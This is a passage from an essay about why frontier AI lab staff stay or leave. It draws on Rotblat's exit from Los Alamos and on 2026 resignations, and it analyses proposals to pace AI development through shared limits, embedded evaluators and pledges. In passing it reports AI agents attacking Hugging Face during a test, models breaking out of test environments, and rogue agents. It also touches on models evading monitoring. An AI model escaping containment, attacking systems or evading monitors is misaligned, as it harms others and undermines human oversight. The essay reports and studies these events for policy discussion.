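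There is much less evidence that staff believed only OpenAI could be trusted. They threatened to leave it for Microsoft, and Campbell defended it only as better than the alternative. Her concern for safety led her to help rescue the company in 2023 and then to oppose it in court in April 2025, when she and eleven other former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

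The trial did not settle why the others signed. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's legal claims, and most of the private messages that became public were between executives. OpenAI may have better evidence. If the company kept a record of when each person signed, researchers could compare the order of signatures with each person's equity, team and manager. Early signatures from the people with the most equity would suggest that money was a motive. If whole teams signed within minutes of their managers, pressure would be a more likely explanation. Messages from safety staff about what Microsoft would do with the technology would be evidence of belief.

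Anthropic's listing may allow a cleaner test. Newly listed companies usually bar employees from selling most of their shares for some months, after which many become free to sell on the same day. Researchers could ask the same employees, shortly before that date and some months after it, whether they would support a costly delay or a law that slowed every lab. If those who sold became much more willing to support such measures than similar colleagues who kept their shares, that would suggest that pay had made them reluctant. It would not be conclusive, because people who already doubt the company may sell first. But if employees who had sold nearly everything still opposed any measure that might cause Anthropic to lose its lead, their shares could no longer be the reason.

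## When belief in the mission moves staff to act against the company

Some people have turned against a project because they still believed in the reason they joined it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did so in 1944, and his reason for joining was close to the replacement claim.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat, who was Polish, realised in 1939 that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible. He later wrote, in a passage The Independent quotes, that he feared someone else would build one, and that "the thought that I would do it did not occur." But he came to think that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, the American-led effort to build it.

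In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day in the war against Germany. He stayed anyway, and the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as explaining that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project "a long time before". He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

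His reason for being there had therefore ceased to apply well before he knew it, because other people controlled the intelligence about Germany. Lab employees who stay because of what a rival might do are in a similar position if they hear about that rival mainly from their own leaders.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985; main part online as *Rotblat Account*), Rotblat asked why they did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to put it off until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, all these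 people were a minority, and most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work.

The scientists who wanted to wait kept their principles, but they chose dates too late for those principles to have any effect. The bomb already existed after the first test, and the United States had dropped two by the time Japan surrendered. A lab employee who plans to press for a pause once the models are really dangerous could make the same mistake.

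Hardly anyone left Los Alamos when the race with Germany ended, which suggests that people who sincerely give a race as their reason for working on something may have other reasons to stay once it ends. The evidence is thin, though. Rotblat was writing forty years later, and he pieced together his colleagues' reasons from conversations before he said he wanted to leave and from much later ones, when their memories may have changed. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He easily showed that it was false, but they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. If another scientist left for moral reasons and gave a similar excuse, historians would not know.

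The comparison with AI labs fails in several ways. Germany had dropped out of the race, but no frontier lab's main rivals have, so an Anthropic employee who stays because of the race is in the position Rotblat was in before the end of 1944, when he stayed too. Staying could also do more good at a lab than at Los Alamos, since a safety researcher may make a model less dangerous, while no physicist was going to make the bomb harmless. Another difference weakens the case for staying. An atomic bomb destroys a city only if someone decides to use it, so Rotblat's colleagues could at least hope to influence that decision later. AI systems can do harm before anyone decides to release them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

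Rotblat spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He thought he could still be swayed by the reasoning that took him to Los Alamos. Of facing a similar situation again, he wrote, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

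*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's full text. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and tried to explain why people who fear AI still build it. He said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

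That combines the replacement claim and the special-trust claim. Coxon replied that trying to solve AI safety at top speed would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought there was a better one. He did not argue that Anthropic was no better than its rivals. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on pacing, but that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

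*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees who were not resigning then confirmed part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing what models are thinking, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, but it is still unusual for a manager at a frontier lab to give both reasons together.

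Hubinger and Marks's support makes Coxon's account of what staff believe much more credible. People who have just quit have a reason to exaggerate their former colleagues' fear, because it makes quitting look sensible. Hubinger and Marks had a reason to downplay it, since their company had already filed to go public. But they did not endorse everything in his posts. Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon thought it was gambling with people's lives.

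### Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and was about to join the evaluator METR. Benton had meant to write about the move eventually, and did so that week because of Coxon. Hubinger, Benton's former manager, had worked with Benton on the same problems and agreed that the danger was extreme, but stayed at Anthropic.

Benton's criticism was aimed at AI companies in general, not Anthropic in particular. Benton warns in the essay that any company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing." Benton wants companies to disclose more about their progress, report near misses as well as incidents, meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and let outsiders verify that they meet those standards. These measures would apply to every lab, so the replacement claim is not an argument against them.

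Benton's move to METR only loosely counts as an act against the company. Anthropic lost a safety researcher, and METR's findings could embarrass the company or slow it down. But a careful lab also needs credible outsiders, because only they can confirm that it is careful.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was more hostile. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company's culture was broken.

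He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures get bigger as models become more capable. He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards have to fail before one person's mistake becomes a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "careful, time-consuming planning".

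OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a way to make AI safe, so Robinson was attacking part of its mission narrative as well as its pursuit of revenue. His years of writing safety reports make him a well-informed critic, but they may also give him a reason to blame the culture instead of the framework he helped write. He seems to have said less about rivals than Coxon did, and he blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. OpenAI could plan more slowly without anyone else's agreement, but a colleague who accepted the replacement claim would object that this might hand the lead to somebody worse.

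Some readers were unimpressed, and 爱范儿 reports a suggestion that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have already cashed in. The request is fair, but it should also apply to staff who publicly defend their employer. Wealth also doesn't explain every case, since Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his wealth when he left OpenAI.

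These cases all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best-known departure from Google came earlier, in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." But he also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure was hardly an act against the company.

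### What the companies did next

Before Coxon resigned, both companies had already paused some evaluations to add monitoring and safeguards, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer. But Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

By early October OpenAI had gone further, cancelling its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, stopping training of its most advanced models and warning more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson's essay came afterwards, so it can't have caused any of this. OpenAI publicly responded to him only by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

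The timing fits better for Coxon, whose resignation came four days before Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But four days is a short time to change a company's position. Amodei announced the delay to pretraining on 30 November, nearly twelve weeks after the resignation, so the timing of the delay is little evidence of a link either way. The summer's incidents had also put both labs under pressure from governments and the public as well as from staff, so it would be a mistake to credit these decisions to one resignation.

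Coxon's effect on his colleagues is easier to trace. Hubinger and Marks were replying to him, and Benton wrote that the resignation was the reason for saying more. Glover argued that one person's refusal makes the next one easier, and these responses are a small example of that happening within a week.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, makes roughly this argument:

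1. No company is ready to build advanced AI safely, and neither is the United States or China.
2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.
3. Governments are not on track to regulate AI sufficiently in time.
4. Independent projects could develop safer AI, but they lack time and people.
5. So people who put safety first should leave the companies and help.

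He rejects the claim that America must beat China to recursive self-improvement, and each American lab's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He also quotes Coxon, who told TIME about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which staff accept the race and just try to do their own part safely.

Bengio knows how this happens because he did something similar. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings, and he now thinks he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He says he isn't judging those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders.

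Carlsmith had defended joining Anthropic eleven months earlier, in an essay that answers many of the points Bengio later made. The two agree on more than their choices suggest. Carlsmith thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic has no adequate plan. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem, and he calls it "nowhere near good enough". He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

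They disagree about Bengio's second premise. Carlsmith thinks frontier labs are unusually well placed to do some valuable things, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publishing the results, setting good industry practices and arguing for the right regulation. He tentatively thinks these outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. Even if they don't, he thinks it can be right to work at a company that does net harm. By default an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but a particular person's work may do enough good to outweigh this, and he gave Hubinger as one example.

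That depends on details that neither essay specifies. In an invented example, the careful lab's risk is 10%, its rival's is 20%, and each has an even chance of leading, so the total risk is 15%.

- A safety team at the careful lab lowers that lab's risk to 9.8%. Total risk falls to 14.9%.
- The team's work also lets the lab release its models sooner, and the faster race adds 0.2 points. Total risk rises to 15.1%, and the team would have done better to leave.
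- The same people join a nonprofit and publish a method that is only half as effective but that both labs adopt. Each lab's risk falls by 0.1 points, and the total is 14.9% with no speeding up.
- They stay at the lab, publish the full method and do not speed up releases. Total risk falls to 14.8%.

A safety researcher deciding whether to stay should therefore find out whether the lab lets its staff publish, and whether it uses their work to be safer or faster. Carlsmith's argument is much weaker for an engineer who mainly makes models more capable. Coxon did pretraining research, so his departure directly reduced the effort going into the race.

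Carlsmith points to the main weakness in his case. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost, and the decisions that would carry such a cost are the ones that matter most. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Bengio's argument is weakest on what happens to the labs after people take his advice. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 staff would refuse to take part in something reckless, and 600 of them leave. The share who would refuse falls from 20% to about 9%, or to 8% if the lab replaces them with people who don't share their concern. A reckless leader would find that lab easier to direct. Bengio could answer that the 1,000 have not stopped the race so far, but that is a reason for them to push harder as well as a reason to leave.

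He also has an interest in the outcome. The letter recruits for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice may still be right, and LawZero could use good researchers, but someone who agrees with all his criticisms of the labs might conclude that a government institute, METR or a campaign for regulation would be a better place to go.

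Bengio's confession about motivated reasoning is harder for people like Carlsmith to answer, because nobody can rule out motivated reasoning in their own case. Carlsmith took precautions. He published his main views before he joined Anthropic, and agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. If that arrangement stopped working, he would see it as a strong reason to leave, and he planned his finances so that he could afford to.

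But Carlsmith accepted shares in the company. In the comments on his essay, a critic objects that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer turns out to be inconvenient. Carlsmith replies that the conflict is real, but that he values what the money could do for charity, his own freedom and his family, and that he might give up the shares later. Another commenter suggests that shares could even help an employee argue for a costly precaution, because the employee can tell colleagues that they will all lose money together.

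### Speaking out while staying

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and told the public what they thought, a course between Bengio's advice and quiet loyalty. Staff had already done this on a much larger scale in July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so worry about the pace extended beyond the two companies that dominate this subject.

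The letter asked for something that could slow every lab, which a believer in the replacement claim can support without contradiction. It was also fairly safe for an employee to sign, because the chief executive had apparently signed it too. *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) names Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among more than a thousand researchers who appear to be the letter's signatories.

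Speaking while employed has a great advantage over leaving because an employee can do it again. A resignation gets attention once, and then the person's knowledge goes out of date. Marks can describe what his team finds next year, and Anthropic has to decide each time he speaks whether to tolerate it.

An employee is much freer to share opinions than information. On 2 October The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted with them because they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting secrets or punishing dissent. Colleagues who are unsure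 what they are allowed to share will probably share less.

This limits what open disagreement can achieve. Hubinger can say he puts the risk above 10%, which is alarming but gives the public nothing specific to act on. To show that a particular training run was dangerous, he might have to reveal details that his employer has good reason to keep secret.

Candour may also replace restraint. When senior staff say openly that their work might kill everyone and then go back to it, their employer may look honest, and so more trustworthy, without having changed anything. The public can judge the employer better if staff who speak out also say which decision they want changed.

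### Counting the people who leave

Coxon, Benton and Shaya Zarkesh all left Anthropic within a few weeks of each other and published their reasons. Their departures are very weak evidence of how many of the company's more than 5,000 staff agree with them, because nobody knows what fraction of people with serious objections resign and say so publicly. If one in ten does, the company would have about 30 objectors, but if only one in a thousand does, it would have about 3,000, which is more than half its staff.

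Most people who leave don't explain why in public, and some give an excuse, as Rotblat had to. Those who do explain are likely to be unusually confident, good at writing or able to bear the consequences. Staff who stay and say nothing may agree, defer or be afraid.

A good anonymous survey could separate these groups, but nobody appears to have published one that asks staff across the frontier labs about strategy, deference or willingness to slow down. The survey Nolan cites is from 2022 and covered machine learning researchers in general, so it can't show what lab staff think now or what they would do about it. Its typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

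Retention figures are not good enough evidence of belief in the mission either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept about 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's figure could reflect strong belief in the mission, but it could also reflect rapidly rising share prices and pleasant colleagues. DeepMind's figure is almost as high, even though the company has no founding story about rescuing AI from a careless rival. The estimates also predate the events of 2026.

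Individual cases are more useful for seeing what separates people who revolt from people who stay. Fear of AI does not seem to be enough to make someone revolt. Coxon, Hubinger, Benton and Carlsmith all think AI could destroy humanity, but Coxon quit, Hubinger stayed and spoke out, Benton left for an evaluator, and Carlsmith joined a lab. They differ more in what they think could change the race. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. Coxon left when he thought agreement between rivals had become possible, and Benton left when outside checks seemed to be what was missing. Carlsmith supports a global halt in principle, but doubts that a lab can bring one about by stopping first, since some competitors say they would continue whatever anyone else did.

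People may decide to leave first and find the theory to justify it afterwards. But if the pattern is right, a lab's staff could become much more willing to restrain it just by seeing a realistic way for its rivals to slow down too, without becoming more afraid or less committed to the mission.

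## Commitments that let staff serve the mission and still slow the company

Staff who accept the replacement claim fear that a rival will gain if their lab slows down. A lab can remove that fear by promising to slow down only if its rivals do too. Staff can support such a promise without giving up the mission as they understand it, and the promise could still slow the company a great deal.

### Slowing down if the rival does

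Suppose two labs are level. Staff at Lab A think their own AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and Lab B's carries 20%. A lab that slows down uses the time to cut its own risk by five percentage points. If only one lab slows, its chance of leading falls from 50% to 20%. With these invented numbers, Lab A's staff would see the total risk like this:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 10% | 17% |
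| Lab A races | 11% | 15% |

For Lab A, slowing alone is the worst outcome, as the replacement claim implies, but slowing together with Lab B is the best. If Lab B's staff see things the same way, neither lab has a safety reason to break a promise to slow if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer if everyone stays at their post but may each leave to chase a hare.

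The promise is much less reliable if staff think worse of their rival. Suppose Lab A's staff put Lab B's risk at 40%, or 35% if it slows. They would expect a total risk of 20% if both labs slow, but only 15% if Lab B slows and Lab A secretly keeps racing. That gives them a safety reason to cheat, and Lab B would be foolish to rely on their word. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating looks safer to them once they put Lab B's risk above about 23%. So even a lab whose staff aren't greedy can be an untrustworthy partner, because they care about safety and distrust other labs.

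Even with the milder numbers, Lab A can't act on its promise unless it knows whether Lab B has slowed. If it has to guess, slowing is the better choice only when it is more than two-thirds sure that Lab B has slowed. Lab B has to guess too. If its staff think Lab A is only 60% sure that Lab B has slowed, they should expect Lab A to race, so they should race too. Both labs could therefore keep racing even if both sincerely want to slow down.

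Imperfect checks would help a lot. Suppose an evaluator inside Lab B would catch it cheating half the time, early enough for Lab A to resume racing without losing ground. Lab A would then need to be only 50% sure that Lab B wouldn't cheat before slowing. If the evaluator caught nine cheats out of ten, 17% would be enough. Lab A would have to let in evaluators too, since its own staff may be tempted to cheat.

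### The proposals of autumn 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from lab employees, starts from this problem, describing each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The letter's website lists 1,171 names, somewhat fewer than Nolan reported, including Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. None of the first 20 people listed works at xAI.

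The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was the letter's strength, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down yet. The wording also meant that signing committed nobody to anything. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate, and in a stag hunt each side has to know that the other is willing to cooperate.

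In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators. Those in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Amodei calls that step the key to verifying any promise about pace. Committing unconditionally is sensible because admitting evaluators puts a lab at little disadvantage if rivals don't follow, and it makes the lab's later promises easier to believe.

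Amodei says the extra time would be for research on today's models, which he calls a "gold mine", and that another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in two, and a perplexity of 4 if it typically gives it one in four, so lower is better. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

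*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, under which developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

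Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. But nobody can yet keep or break this promise because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

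Four days later came the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

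| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier, and perhaps less safe, reinforcement learning. He would judge models by a capability score and by how easily they evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up research at each lab, and have auditors inside the labs check the results.

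In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Both superpowers then moved their testing underground and carried out more tests than before. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, and a perplexity limit could likewise be worth having even if labs moved some of their effort elsewhere.

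In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the proposal despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, because even a flawed standard would give people more time and labs could amend it. They use a silly example to show how a lab could cheat. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text with a Z in it. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance suddenly once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

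### Whose yardstick?

Any measure used to set a limit will favor some company. Two models might predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12 units. If one company's software splits the sentence into 10 pieces and the other's splits it into 15, their losses per piece are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim says Anthropic splits text into many more pieces than OpenAI does, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. An Anthropic employee could easily suspect that OpenAI chose perplexity because it puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, and an OpenAI employee could suspect that Kaplan objected for the same reason.

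Neither suspicion is well supported. Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing labs among the proposal's problems, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. Kaplan bases his argument on OpenAI's own results, and his alternative would hardly favour his company. nostalgebraist found Anthropic ahead on the public version of the capability index that Kaplan wants to include, so Anthropic might well reach a limit on it first.

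But an argument can be both good and self-serving. Zarkesh thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to separate its objections from its competitive interests. He adds that labs will still need to trust each other even with evaluators, because some cases will be ambiguous and each lab will have to believe that the other is trying to follow the spirit of the agreement. Definitions can make such cases rarer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a limit on the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. Their definition has to work even if companies relabel their research, so they would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than exempt dangerous research.

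The exchange of loss curves is a small example of conditional cooperation. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI published its figures even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo thanking the company and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's. A lab gives up much less by sharing a graph than by slowing down, but the exchange gave each lab a little evidence that the other would respond in kind.

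### Antitrust law

American labs can't settle all this among themselves without legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay better products look a lot like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. Good intentions are a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it ruled against a society of engineers for banning competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe structures.

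Benton therefore lists legal cover among the things that pacing lacks, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A lab can lawfully slow down by itself. Publicly stating what it would do if others slowed is probably less risky than negotiating with them in private, though a court might still infer an agreement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Staff who hear that antitrust law prevents an agreement can reasonably ask whether their company has sought that guidance.

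A law that limited every lab would avoid the problem of one company weakening itself alone, and no lab would have to rely on another's promises. In November Amodei proposed legislation with embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's employees can hold the company's lobbyists to that proposal.

### "Only if everyone else does"

A lab can use a conditional promise as a permanent excuse not to slow down. If it has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%, below the two-thirds that Lab A needed in the example. If the condition also covers Chinese labs, or a start-up that nobody has heard of yet, it may never be met.

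The condition can apply to only some labs, however. If the two leading labs are six months ahead of the rest, they can agree to slow by three months and still keep their lead. Lab leaders can also say which rivals they mean, what evidence would satisfy them and by what date they will reconsider. Labs can make small delays without any agreement. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic's six-week delay was also its own decision.

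OpenAI and Anthropic have now both said publicly that they want shared limits, so each has met part of the other's condition for slowing down. Their staff can now ask which limit the leaders would accept this month and who should check compliance, instead of whether the leaders would slow down if others did.

### Evaluators who need permission

If the promise depends on verification, the evaluators' independence matters a lot. In METR's review of Anthropic, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they can't see, which is better than not being told. But a rival lab deciding whether to slow down would also want to see the evidence.

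Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access like that of its internal risk teams. They would report incidents and track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. With several organisations involved, the company can't easily dismiss them all for being difficult.

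The company could still ask embedded evaluators to leave. Mowshowitz complains that under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government would probably see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had chosen. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't turn its supervisor away. Until the law gives evaluators that kind of power, staff can give them some of it by treating an evaluator's removal, or a sudden increase in redactions, as a reason to object.

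### Writing down what would make you leave

An employee can make a conditional promise too. Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb ended when Germany gave up, and an employee who stays at a lab because of its rivals could write down now what would end theirs. A useful condition names something observable and says what the employee will do about it:

- If the company ends an evaluator's access, I will object in writing within a week.
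- If our main rivals accept a workable limit and we refuse it, I will stop working on capabilities.
- If leaders train a model that their own safety team advised against, and give no reason within a month, I will resign.

Some evidence suggests that this format helps. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests in 2006 and found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had planned "if X happens, I will do Y". Most of the goals were things like exercising or studying, and none involved giving up a large sum of money. Public examples from the labs are scarce, though Carlsmith's condition about his freedom to publish comes close.

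Companies tend to abandon written conditions when keeping them starts to hurt the business. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind offers an older example. When Google bought the lab in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. In February 2025, Google removed its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, co-signed the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The replacement claim, that someone worse would lead if the company held back, had become a reason to abandon a condition that people had set to protect the mission.

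Sometimes the original condition was a mistake. An employee can allow for this by changing conditions only at a fixed time, perhaps every six months, and never in the week when one comes true. The employee can also give a copy of the conditions to a friend outside the industry who doesn't own shares in it. The employee will then have to explain any new interpretation to someone with no reason to want it, though the friend can't enforce anything.

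### Pledges that take effect together

A person who resigns alone bears the full burden and may achieve little. A conditional pledge avoids both problems by binding nobody until enough people have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for lab researchers. They would sign with their real names on a secure website that checks where they work. The site would publish a running total for each lab without identifying the labs, and would reveal signatories' names only if the pledge took effect. Signatories would then stop advancing capabilities. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

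Suppose the walkout begins once 1,000 staff have signed in total, and 900 of them work at the most careful lab. It would cripple that lab and barely affect its rivals, which is what believers in the replacement claim fear. Requiring signatures from a fifth of the researchers at each leading lab would make the trigger much harder to reach, but would remove that reason not to sign.

Some signatories won't keep their word. Members of the Free State Project, an American libertarian group, promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed. They reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. Taking leave is easier than moving house, so lab staff might keep their pledges more often, but organisers should probably require well more signatures than the number of participants they need before the pledge takes effect. American labour law may not protect those who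 take part. It protects many employees who act together over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover a walkout over company strategy.

The mass threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 worked, but Microsoft had offered those staff jobs, whereas employers would oppose a staff pledge to slow every lab. The pledge would also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

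### Talking to people at other labs

Staff who know a rival only from the news can't judge whether it would keep a promise. Zarkesh changed his mind about OpenAI partly through conversations with people at other labs. The people he met may have been unusually thoughtful, since reckless people have less reason to discuss safety with a former competitor. Regular contact over several years would give a fairer picture than a few months would.

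Rotblat helped build something like this for nuclear weapons. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who attended as individuals. They discussed ways to detect secret tests, including sealed automatic seismic stations, and historians often give the conferences some credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. Lab employees holding similar meetings would have to avoid trade secrets and commercial plans, for legal and contractual reasons. They could still discuss what would make each of them object and which checks they would trust.

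### Legal protection for reporting a danger

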